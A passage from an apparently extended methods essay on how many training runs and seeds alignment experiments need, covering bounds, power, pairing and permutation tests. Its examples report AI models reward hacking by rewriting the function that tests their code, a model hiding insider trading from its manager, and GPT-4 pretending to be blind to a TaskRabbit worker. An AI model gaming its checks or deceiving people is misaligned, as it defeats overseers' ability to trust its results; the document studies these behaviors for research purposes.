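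Low total variation doesn't prove that a run at 0% will stay there, because the curve is also flat before a jump. Measurements of the network's internals can help distinguish the two cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to work out whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. During the flat stretch, a measure computed from the weights showed steady progress, which distinguished these networks from ones trained on noise. The time until the drop depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which training examples the network saw.

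This approach requires researchers to know which internal change to look for. For misalignment, a direction in the model's activations might work, but only if it starts to change before the answers do.

### When reward hacking begins

Two studies of reward hacking have enough repeated runs to compare these explanations. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with GRPO, using ten seeds per condition. The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that tests its code. They counted a run as reward hacking if answers that cheated this way came to outnumber correct ones.

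In the baseline condition with hard problems, where the model initially solved about 20%, all ten runs learned to reward hack. With an easier set, where it initially solved 49%, only six did. Hacking also started an average of 70 steps later in those six, so the other four runs might just have needed more time. Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy runs from 400 steps to 800, and the rate of hacking barely changed in any of them. The four runs might still have started hacking after step 800, but a 70-step delay can't explain why they hadn't started by then. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent correct answers compete with the hack for reinforcement.

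In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking begins, using a similar flaw. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the flaw. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with eight recipes, ten times each. When they split the ten runs of a recipe into two sets of five, the median onsets of the two sets differed by 24% on average. Even with five runs, a team would have only a rough idea of when hacking usually begins.

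Their analysis records the last training step as the onset for any run that never reaches the threshold. A run that would have started hacking one step later therefore gets the same value as a run that would never have started. For the recipe with a lower learning rate, both their simulator, which predicts the onset before training, and the real runs used for comparison predicted the onset with zero error, probably because almost no run reached the threshold and nearly every onset was recorded as the last step.

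If a run ends without reaching the threshold, statisticians call its onset step censored, meaning that the onset is known only to be later than the last step, if it comes at all. It is clearer to report how many runs reached the threshold and then give the onset steps for those runs alone.

### Bounds for yes-or-no outcomes

Once a team has classified each run as showing the behavior or not, it can use the count to estimate p, the probability that a new run of the recipe shows the behavior. This estimate assumes that the runs are independent.

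If none of n runs shows it, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For three runs:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so 1 − p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37 and p ≈ 63%

If none of ten runs shows the behavior, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a run shows it, is 26%, because 1 − p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74. With only three clean runs, the bound is 63%, so the recipe could still produce the behavior more often than not.

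If a fraction p of the recipe's runs show the behavior, the probability that all three runs show it is p³. Setting p³ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 37% for p, so the behavior could still be absent from most runs of the recipe.

A team can also work out in advance how many runs it needs to see a behavior at least once. If the behavior appears in one run in five, n runs all miss it with probability 0.8ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it, this must be at most 0.05:

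n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4

The team therefore needs 14 runs. Thirteen would give a 94.5% chance.

| Runs | Upper bound if no run shows the behavior | Lower bound if every run shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 14 | 19% | 81% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

These are one-sided bounds, which suit questions like "how common could this failure be?" For mixed results, the usual choice is a two-sided interval that allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Six of the ten runs on the easier problems reward-hacked, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. One of the three runs in the healthcare experiment collapsed, which gives 1% to 91%.

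A few normal runs are not enough to show that a recipe never collapses. One of the healthcare recipes had four normal runs. Sumit and colleagues put the chance of this at 30–50% if the recipe collapsed as often as the unstable ones, which they say collapse in between one in five and one in three runs. The correct figures for those rates are 41% (0.8⁴) and 20% ((2/3)⁴). Their point still holds, because even 20% is too high to rule out collapses.

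Rarer outcomes take many more runs to detect. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each on a new geometry task. Only 15 of them, or 5.4%, reached at least 30% accuracy on a test that combined cities from two separate regions. Ten runs would have a 57% chance of missing an outcome this rare, and about 54 runs would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it. Low pretraining loss did not predict success, since only two of the 15 successful runs were among the 27 with the lowest loss.

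As with the MultiBERTs, repeating only the fine-tuning would not have revealed this variation. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models again with 14 seeds each, the models that had done clearly well or badly mostly did so again.

### Why a safety claim may need the share of runs

Suppose two training recipes both produce models that give misaligned answers 6% of the time on average. With recipe A, every run's model has that 6% rate. With recipe B, nine runs in ten produce a model that never gives misaligned answers, and one in ten produces a model that gives them 60% of the time.

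The two recipes pose very different risks for a company that plans to train one model and release it to millions of people. With A, the company can be confident that the model will be mildly misaligned. With B, it will probably get a harmless model but has a 10% chance of getting a very harmful one. The share of misaligned runs reveals that chance, but the average doesn't.

The two recipes also call for different remedies. With B, the company can test each model and discard the bad ones, as long as the test detects the problem. Retraining with A won't help because every run gives the same result, so the company has to change the recipe. The distinction also matters when judging a safety measure, because one that cuts the average rate from 6% to 3% may have made bad runs half as common or made each bad model misbehave half as often.

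The average rate is still the right number for some purposes, such as predicting the total number of misaligned answers if many companies each trained their own model with the recipe. The share of runs that show the behavior leaves out severity, so a team should also report how often the behavior occurs within each group of runs. When scores scatter around a single value, the share depends mostly on where the team puts the cut-off.

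For the programming problems, Wong and colleagues mainly report the percentage of runs that hacked. For a medical chat task, they instead report the average rate at which the model agreed with patients' wrong guesses, because it already did so some of the time before training.

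## How many runs a comparison needs

When the scores in each arm scatter around a single value, a team can compare two recipes by their average scores. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference relative to the variation between runs. If the team roughly knows that variation, it can estimate the number before the main experiment.

### The formula

Suppose a team compares two recipes by training n runs of each and giving every run a score. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores among runs of either recipe, and let Δ be the smallest true difference between the recipes that the team wants to detect. Each recipe's average score has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

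The team calls a difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the recipes are truly equal, this happens 5% of the time. When the true difference is Δ, the measured differences scatter around Δ instead, and the share of them that pass the threshold is the statistical power. In a bell curve, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the center. For a power of 80%, Δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

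n per arm ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

| Δ divided by σ | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 45 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

The last column includes a correction for not knowing σ exactly, which matters most in the bottom rows. Because the ratio is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

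For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the constant rises from 15.7 to 21. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this stricter standard for their Greek models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. At 80% power they would need 8 and 30, which is probably also more than they could have run.

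Testing more arms also requires more runs. A team that compares ten datasets with one control has ten chances of a false alarm. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by ten, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the number of runs by about 70%.

Large effects need few runs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, a 2026 paper on language model design, trained each small model with four seeds. The designs it mainly compares differed by 0.40 to 1.05 on a measure of prediction error, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.08. Four seeds were plenty because even the smallest difference was at least five times the standard deviation.

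### A variance budget for reinforcement learning

Verma (2026) calls this calculation a variance budget in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, the budget is 16 runs per arm to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. These numbers match the table's rows for ratios of 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

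Verma concludes that most small gains reported in reinforcement learning would not hold up under such a budget. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 5 points. Most of the repeated reinforcement learning runs described earlier had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point on benchmark averages. If σ is 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain takes only six runs per arm. Many papers have fewer than six, but they fall short by much less than if they needed 99.

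The book correctly states that σ must be estimated from independent runs, not from fluctuations in one run's score during training or the uncertainty from a finite test set. One caption describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the table above it gives 16 as the number needed. With three runs per arm and a σ of 5 points, the power to detect that gain is only about 16%.

A team can also lower σ instead of adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut σ to about a third of its value in the usual 16-bit format. The required number of runs fell from 56 to about 6 or 7, since it depends on the square of σ. But changing the format changes the recipe, so this helps only if the team is willing to study the 4-bit version. A larger test set is a safer way to reduce σ, but it removes only the part that comes from sampling.

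### Very small samples

The value 1.96 is correct only when σ is known. An estimate of σ from a few runs is sometimes far too low, which makes an ordinary difference look large. The t-test corrects for this with a higher threshold. For two arms with equal variances, the threshold is 2.31 with five runs per arm, 2.78 with three, and 4.30 with two. If the true difference is three times σ, the formula gives two runs per arm, but a t-test on two runs per arm has only about 39% power.

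Welch's version of the t-test allows the arms to have different standard deviations, s₁ and s₂:

t = (difference between the averages) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared this test with the bootstrap described earlier, applied to the difference between two arms. In their opening example, the two algorithms were the same program, run five times under each label on HalfCheetah, the simulated running task. Welch's test still gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference, 259 to 1,564 points, excluded zero.

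One false positive proves little, since a test at the 5% level should produce one in about every twenty comparisons where no real difference exists. Colas and colleagues therefore took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and counted how often each test found a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. They suspect that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the distribution of scores seemed to have two peaks.

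The bootstrap gives too many false positives with five scores for two reasons. Redrawing from five scores makes the standard error about 11% too small on average, because the method in effect divides by five instead of four. The bootstrap also lacks the t-test's higher threshold. The combined effect is the same as using a threshold of about 1.75 instead of the correct 2.31, which gives a false positive rate of about 12% for bell-shaped scores. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

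A worked example compares two variants of an algorithm. In five pilot runs each, the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1. The calculated chance of missing a true difference of that size was 51% with five runs of each variant and 19% with ten. When the comparison was then made with ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

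Their figure of 10 assumes a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The two-sided formula gives 12. They also set Δ to the difference seen in the pilot, which is risky because a pilot of five runs can easily exaggerate it. Setting Δ to the smallest difference that would matter is safer.

### How poorly a few runs measure σ

The formula needs σ, and a small pilot gives only a rough value. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true σ is the estimate multiplied by these factors:

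| Runs in the pilot | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |

The pilot showed that σ was too large to ignore, but its estimate was too imprecise for the team to choose a number of runs. The first row gives the same range as earlier, 2.3 to 27.7 points, for the Greek runs' estimate of 4.4. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points with 80% power takes, by the formula, 3 runs per arm at the lower end of that range and about 300 at the upper end.

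*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, a 2026 study of errors in the notes that AI agents keep for themselves, used 44 seeds for one experiment. An estimate of the spread between seeds from a subset of three would have been off by a factor of four.

Underestimating σ is the more harmful error, because it leads to experiments that are too small. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the true σ is 1 and a team wants to detect a difference of 0.9, which takes 17 runs per arm for 80% power. If the team estimates σ at 0.6 from a five-run pilot, which is low but not unusual, it will plan for seven runs per arm and have slightly less than 50% power. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs for each algorithm. That is sound advice for a simulation that takes little compute, but it is more runs than most alignment projects can manage for the whole experiment.

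### Pooling σ across conditions

A project with many arms can estimate σ without a large pilot by combining the variation within all of them:

pooled variance = sum of (runs − 1) × variance of each arm / sum of (runs − 1)

An arm with two runs contributes half the squared difference between them. The formula's denominator is the number of degrees of freedom, which determines how precise the estimate is. A single arm of 20 runs has 19 degrees of freedom, and so do 19 arms of two runs each, taken together.

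Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this method to study five changes to the design of a small language model. He trained 16 combinations of the changes, 15 with two seeds each and one with five, which gives 15 + 4 = 19 degrees of freedom. The pooled standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036, with a 95% interval of about 0.0027 to 0.0053. With a single pair, the 95% interval would have run from about half the estimate to 32 times the estimate.

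The repeats changed the conclusions. With one seed per combination, Sengupta had estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, a standard method that assumes most effects are zero. Most of the changes did have an effect, so the estimated standard deviation, about 0.020, was nearly six times too large. Only three of the five changes were distinguishable from noise at that level. With the pooled estimate, a fourth change was also distinguishable, as were several interactions in which one change altered the benefit of another.

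Pooling assumes that σ is the same in every arm, and two runs per arm are too few to check. Sengupta also notes that combinations with the same seed used the same data, so their errors may not be independent. In alignment experiments, the equal-σ assumption often fails because a control arm with almost no misaligned answers has little room to vary, while a treated arm can vary a lot. It is better to pool treated arms with each other than with the control.

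### The smallest possible p-value

Some teams prefer a permutation test because it doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve. The test compares the real split of the scores with every other possible split. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to split the six scores. If every treated run beats every control run, only the mirror image of the real split is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible. With four runs per arm, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

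*Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, a 2025 paper on models that revise their own text, compared two training recipes with three seeds each. The worst run of one recipe beat the best run of the other by 4.4 percentage points on the main test. The permutation p-value is still 0.10, but the evidence for a difference is very strong because seeds within each recipe differed by only a fraction of a point. A t-test would show this, though it assumes roughly bell-shaped scores.

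The smallest p-value a permutation test can produce is a limit on its resolution, which is separate from its power. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) makes this distinction after confusing the two in its first draft. With four runs per arm, the test can reach significance only if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, which may be unlikely for a modest effect.

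With samples this small, it makes sense to set a minimum effect size before seeing the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this when a permutation test has few possible rearrangements, and treats the test's p-value only as supporting evidence.

### Two single runs

If a team knows σ from earlier work, it can draw a conclusion from one run per arm, but only about a large gap. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it is significant at the 5% level only above 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. For a σ of 4.4 points, the gap would have to exceed 12.2 points. A true difference of 2.77σ would reach significance only half the time, and 80% power requires a true difference of about 4σ.

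In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used this rule to work out how many seeds fairness research needs. They fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured how much its accuracy differed between groups of speakers. The ratio in the table is the highest group word error rate divided by the lowest. The normalized gap is the difference between those two rates divided by the overall error rate.

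| Speaker groups and measure | σ | Runs per arm to detect a difference of 0.5 | Runs per arm to detect a difference of 1.0 | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |

The number of runs needed varies widely between measures of the same six models, and also with the training data. When Ginjala and colleagues trained on 960 hours of speech instead of 460, the number of runs needed for the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one. They warn that the figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that 94 should be read as more runs than anyone will train.

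The thresholds in the last column are too low because they treat a σ estimated from six runs as exact. With the t-test's multiplier for six runs, the gap must exceed 3.64σ, which raises the 0.30 threshold to 0.39. With σ estimated from only three runs, the threshold is 6.1σ, and two single Greek models would have to differ by about 27 points.

### Pairing runs by seed

A team can give the treated and control arms the same list of seeds and compare the two runs that share each seed. If a seed that produces a high score in one arm tends to do so in the other, subtracting removes the shared part. With the same σ in both arms and a correlation of ρ between paired scores, the number of runs becomes

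n per arm ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)²

If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the number of runs needed to a tenth. A correlation of zero leaves the number unchanged, and a negative correlation makes pairing worse than using independent runs.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested the effect of pairing in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy by reinforcement learning. In one arm, the government could also pay a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the government's objective. When the objective combined output and equality, the payments lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing, but an analysis that ignored the pairing could not exclude zero.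 Sharma suggests that each seed leads the government to one of a few broad tax regimes and that adding the payment rarely changes which one.

Fine-tuning runs may not behave like this. Tiny differences between runs can grow during training, so two runs with the same seed but different data may soon have little in common. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 tutorial, treats the runs of different algorithms as unpaired.

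Matching only one source of randomness between arms usually helps little. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 2025 study of training with limited data, trained five small language models for each way of varying the seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when starting weights and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If these figures are accurate, sharing the data order between arms would remove at most about 14% of the variance, and sharing the starting weights about 23%. Five models are too few to measure such small reductions precisely.

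The speech experiment is more encouraging. Ginjala and colleagues trained three versions of the model, each compressing the audio by a different amount, with the same three seeds. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the normalized ethnicity gap and the compression for 8%. The remaining 7% is small, so each seed shifted all three versions similarly, with a correlation of roughly 0.9 between versions. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and the correlation was much lower for some other measures. All three versions also trained on the same recordings. A comparison of insecure and secure code is closest to this setup if both datasets contain answers to the same prompts in the same order.

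Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, show how cheap a well-paired experiment can be. They trained a 51-million-parameter language model from scratch in three arms with eight seeds each, and runs with the same seed had identical starting weights and data order. All 24 runs cost $15.58. The smallest difference they could expect to detect with 80% power was

2.9 × (standard deviation of the paired differences) / √(number of pairs)

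One experiment tested a change to the attention step that the researcher Zhai had proposed earlier in 2026. The limit was 2.9 × 0.00177 / √8 = 0.0018 in loss, and the measured improvement was 0.0029 (p = 0.002). The multiplier 2.9 is slightly too low, since a t-test on eight pairs needs about 3.3, but the improvement also exceeds the limit calculated with 3.3.

Pairing has drawbacks when runs are few. With five runs per arm, an unpaired t-test has eight degrees of freedom but a paired one has only four, because each pair counts as one observation. The exact test for pairs also has fewer possible p-values than the unpaired exact test. It tries every combination of signs for the differences, so with n pairs the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/2ⁿ.

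| Runs per arm | Smallest p, unpaired permutation test | Smallest p, paired sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a 2026 paper on combining several judges, reports a pilot with three pairs and differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three favored the same arm, but the sign-flip p-value is 0.25 and the 95% interval runs from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper doesn't conclude that the benefit is zero. To show that there is no important benefit, a team must set the smallest important difference in advance and then get an interval that lies entirely within that margin.

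Three seeds can be enough to show that two variants are equivalent when runs vary very little. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on language model design, retrained each of its variants with three seeds and showed that two of the variants were equivalent to within 0.01 in loss (p = 0.003).

Pairing is most useful with a larger number of seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, pairs its runs by seed and uses up to 32 seeds per comparison. With fewer than six seeds, a team should pair only if it has good reason to expect a high correlation, and it should choose the test before seeing the scores.

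### A worked example

Suppose a team expects models trained with the control recipe to give misaligned answers 5% of the time, and models trained with the treated recipe 25% of the time. The team decides in advance that an increase of less than 10 percentage points wouldn't matter. It trains three pilot models per arm, with different seeds, and grades one answer from each model to each of 200 questions.

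| Arm | Misaligned answers in three pilot runs | Mean | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3%, 5%, 7% | 5% | 4 |
| Treated | 15%, 28%, 32% | 25% | 79 |

The two arms' results don't overlap, but the permutation p-value can't be lower than 0.10, and Welch's test gives about 0.055. The team had planned to continue regardless of the pilot's results, so it uses the pilot only to estimate σ.

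The pooled variance is (4 + 79)/2 = 41.5, which gives a σ of 6.4 points. With that σ, three runs per arm would be just about enough to detect a 20-point difference. But the estimate has only four degrees of freedom, and the true σ could well be higher. The true value is less than 1.56 times such an estimate about four times out of five, so the team plans for 1.56 × 6.4, or 10 points. The expected 20-point difference is then twice σ, and the t-test column gives six runs per arm. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 17 runs per arm.

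The team keeps its pilot runs and trains three more per arm. The new control runs score 4%, 8% and 3%, and the new treated runs 19%, 36% and 20%. The means are still 5% and 25%, and the variances are now 4.4 and 68. The standard error of the difference is

√(4.4/6 + 68/6) ≈ 3.5 points

so t = 20/3.5, or about 5.8, and p is about 0.0015. The permutation test gives 0.002. Because the variances are so unequal, Welch's test uses 5.6 degrees of freedom instead of ten, and the 95% interval for the increase is 11 to 29 points. The whole interval lies above 10 points, so the team can conclude that the treated recipe causes an increase large enough to matter. The interval is too wide to say whether the rate rises by 12 points or 28.

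The treated scores range from 15% to 36% and show no sign of forming two groups. If they had split, with some runs near 0% and others near 60%, the team should have compared the number of misaligned runs instead of the averages. With no misaligned runs in the control arm, at least five of the six treated runs would have to be misaligned for the difference to be significant, because four out of six gives p = 0.06.

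### Splitting a budget between runs and answers

An extra run reduces the variance more than extra answers do, but it usually costs far more. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

answers per run ≈ √( (cost of a run / cost of an answer) × (sampling variance of one answer / between-run variance) )

In the treated arm, the sampling variance of one answer is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. With 200 answers per run, sampling accounts for about 9 of the 79 squared points in the pilot. The other 70 come from differences between runs, which is 0.0070 when rates are written as fractions. If a run costs $32, the price given earlier for GPT-4o, and sampling and grading an answer costs one cent, the best number is

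√(3,200 × 0.1875/0.0070) ≈ 290 answers per run

If a run of a small model costs only 35 cents, the best number falls to about 31, and the team should spend most of its money on more runs.

The exact number isn't critical. At $32 per run, anything from 100 to 800 answers gives a standard error within about 5% of the best. The number of runs matters much more, as these ways of spending $204 on the treated arm show:

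| Runs | Answers per run | Standard error of the arm's mean (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,200 | 8.4 | can't be estimated |
| 3 | 3,600 | 4.8 | ±20.8 |
| 5 | 880 | 3.8 | ±10.5 |
| 6 | 200 | 3.6 | ±9.3 |

The margin shrinks faster than the standard error because the t multiplier falls from 4.30 with three runs to 2.57 with six.

Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The interval from resampling the recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

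The two arms can have different numbers of runs. Based on the pilot, eight treated runs and four control runs would give a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference, compared with 3.7 for six of each. The control arm's variance is small and more than half of it comes from sampling, so sampling more answers per run helps more there than adding runs. But the team shouldn't cut the control arm much below four runs, because three pilot runs are weak evidence that it is so stable.

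## What a single run can and cannot establish

The case against single-seed results is a short argument:

1. The claim is about a training recipe, not about one trained model.
2. Each run is one random draw from the models that the recipe can produce.
3. With one run per arm, nobody knows how much those models vary.
4. Therefore nobody can tell whether the intervention or chance caused the difference between two arms.

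The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. But each premise has exceptions, and researchers who train only once usually rely on one of these exceptions.

### Testing the premises

Some claims are about one model, such as the results a company reports from testing a model before release. Sellam and colleagues call such a model an artifact and distinguish it from the procedure that produced it. "Training on insecure code causes misalignment" is a claim about a procedure, because it predicts what will happen when someone else trains a model on insecure code.

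It is easy to mistake a result about one model for a result about a method. In an example from Sellam and colleagues, a BERT model has a gender bias score of 0.35, and an intervention lowers it to 0.25. Applying the intervention from the start of pretraining gives a new model with a score of 0.30. The drop to 0.25 is a change within one model, but the scores of 0.25 and 0.30 come from separately pretrained models. Real scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds, so a gap of 0.05 is almost no evidence about which method is better.

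Using the same seed for both arms doesn't rule out training randomness as the cause of their differences, though it is a common reply to the premise about random draws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used the same seed for its misaligned models and their harmless controls, and argues that the differences between them therefore can't come from training randomness. That claim is too strong, because arms that share a seed can still diverge once their training answers differ. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks that were stable under ordinary training noise diverged after larger changes. Jordan replicated the finding that a one-bit change can produce the full variation between runs, although the result depended on the length of training.

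Sharing a seed removes noise only as far as the paired runs are correlated, and a single pair can't reveal that correlation.

A single run can help identify which benchmarks are noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They also measured how much benchmark scores moved over the last checkpoints of one run. Benchmarks that moved more within a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

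A single run is a weaker guide to behaviors that some runs acquire and others don't. The ten runs that Wong and colleagues extended were each steady, but six reward-hacked and four did not. Someone watching only one of them would have concluded that the recipe was predictable.

Resampling a trained model's answers is a weak substitute for retraining it with several seeds. *SHARD* (2026) describes an alignment method tested on seven models. The researchers had too little compute to retrain all seven this way, so they resampled the answers of two trained models five times on 50 prompts. They say that this doesn't replace retraining.

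The argument's conclusion is slightly too broad. A researcher can attribute a difference to the intervention after one run per arm, but only with outside evidence that the standard deviation between runs is small compared with the difference.

### Four kinds of claim

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on human-like misbehavior in AI needs stronger evidence. The evidence has to match the claim, so they don't propose one standard for every paper. The number of runs an experiment needs likewise depends on the claim it is meant to support.

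| Claim | Example | Can one run support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A behavior can occur | A model trained on insecure code can recommend violence | Yes, with a control run and a check for judge error |
| A recipe usually causes it | Training on reckless medical advice usually makes a model misaligned | No |
| One recipe causes more of it than another | Telling a model that cheating is allowed reduces its other misbehavior | Only if the gap is large compared with a known σ |
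| A recipe does not cause it | Learning to reward hack does not make a model broadly misaligned | No |

One run is weak evidence that a training setup usually produces a behavior. If that run shows the behavior, the 95% lower bound described earlier, on the share of runs that would show it, is 5%. Even if "usually" means only "more than half the time", five runs out of five would have to show the behavior to raise that bound above half.

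The same calculation in reverse applies to claims that training does not cause an effect. After one run without the effect, the upper bound on the share of runs that would show it is 95%, at 95% confidence. A negative claim also needs enough answers per model to detect the smallest effect that matters.

One run per recipe gives weak evidence about which of two recipes has the higher average score. If the averages differ by σ, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and scores follow a bell curve, the recipe with the higher average scores higher in 76% of single-run comparisons. This falls to 64% when the difference is half of σ and rises to 92% when it is 2σ.

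The best defense of single runs in exploratory work is that being right 76% of the time is useful when deciding what to try next. Gupta and colleagues accept this defense if the paper presents its findings as tentative. They also accept that preliminary evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and incident reporting when the possible harm is severe, though the need to act early doesn't make the evidence stronger.

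### What an existence claim still needs

One run seems enough to show that something can happen, because a single counterexample refutes "this never happens". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a study that takes this position. A model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The study's researchers called their single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often the behavior would happen.

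Even a careful claim based on a single example depends on what else could have produced that example. In a well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, since the model couldn't. The transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the deception was also prompted. The example shows that the model could write the lie, but not that it would come up with the plan alone.

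The run most often missing from a fine-tuning experiment is a control. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other about excrement. The judge still rated 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned. If a team trains the same model on insecure code and finds a rate of 5%, it has shown that a fine-tuned model can give misaligned answers, but not that the security holes contributed to them.

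Judges also add errors. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly on the cut-off, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Even a good judge will wrongly flag some harmless answers if the sample is large enough. A judge that does so 1% of the time has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 400 such answers. Someone should read the flagged answers before a paper claims that a behavior occurs at all. Grading a control model with the same judge shows how many flags to expect from error alone. These checks take little effort compared with a second training run, and without them a second run may repeat the judge's mistake.

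### An effect too large to be noise

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes 104 single-seed runs, which makes it a good case for testing the arguments for training only once. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. The researchers also trained harmless controls for twelve of the thirteen datasets, using the same prompts but with good answers.

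For each behavior, the benchmark reports

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behavior.

Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.565 over the thirteen datasets, while the shifts in the controls were near zero. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the standard deviation across seeds (σ) exceeded 0.72, assuming σ is the same for misaligned and control runs. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so seed variation can't explain this result. Repeating all the runs would add little evidence that these datasets changed the model.

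More seeds also wouldn't settle what changed. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its worse answers may come from lost competence.

The ranking of the models is less certain. The benchmark treats two models as tied only if their 95% intervals overlap, and those intervals don't include variation between runs. Each model's score is an average over thirteen runs, so a difference between two models is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × σ × √(2/13), or 0.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Dividing each observed difference by 0.77 gives the largest σ at which that difference would still be significant.

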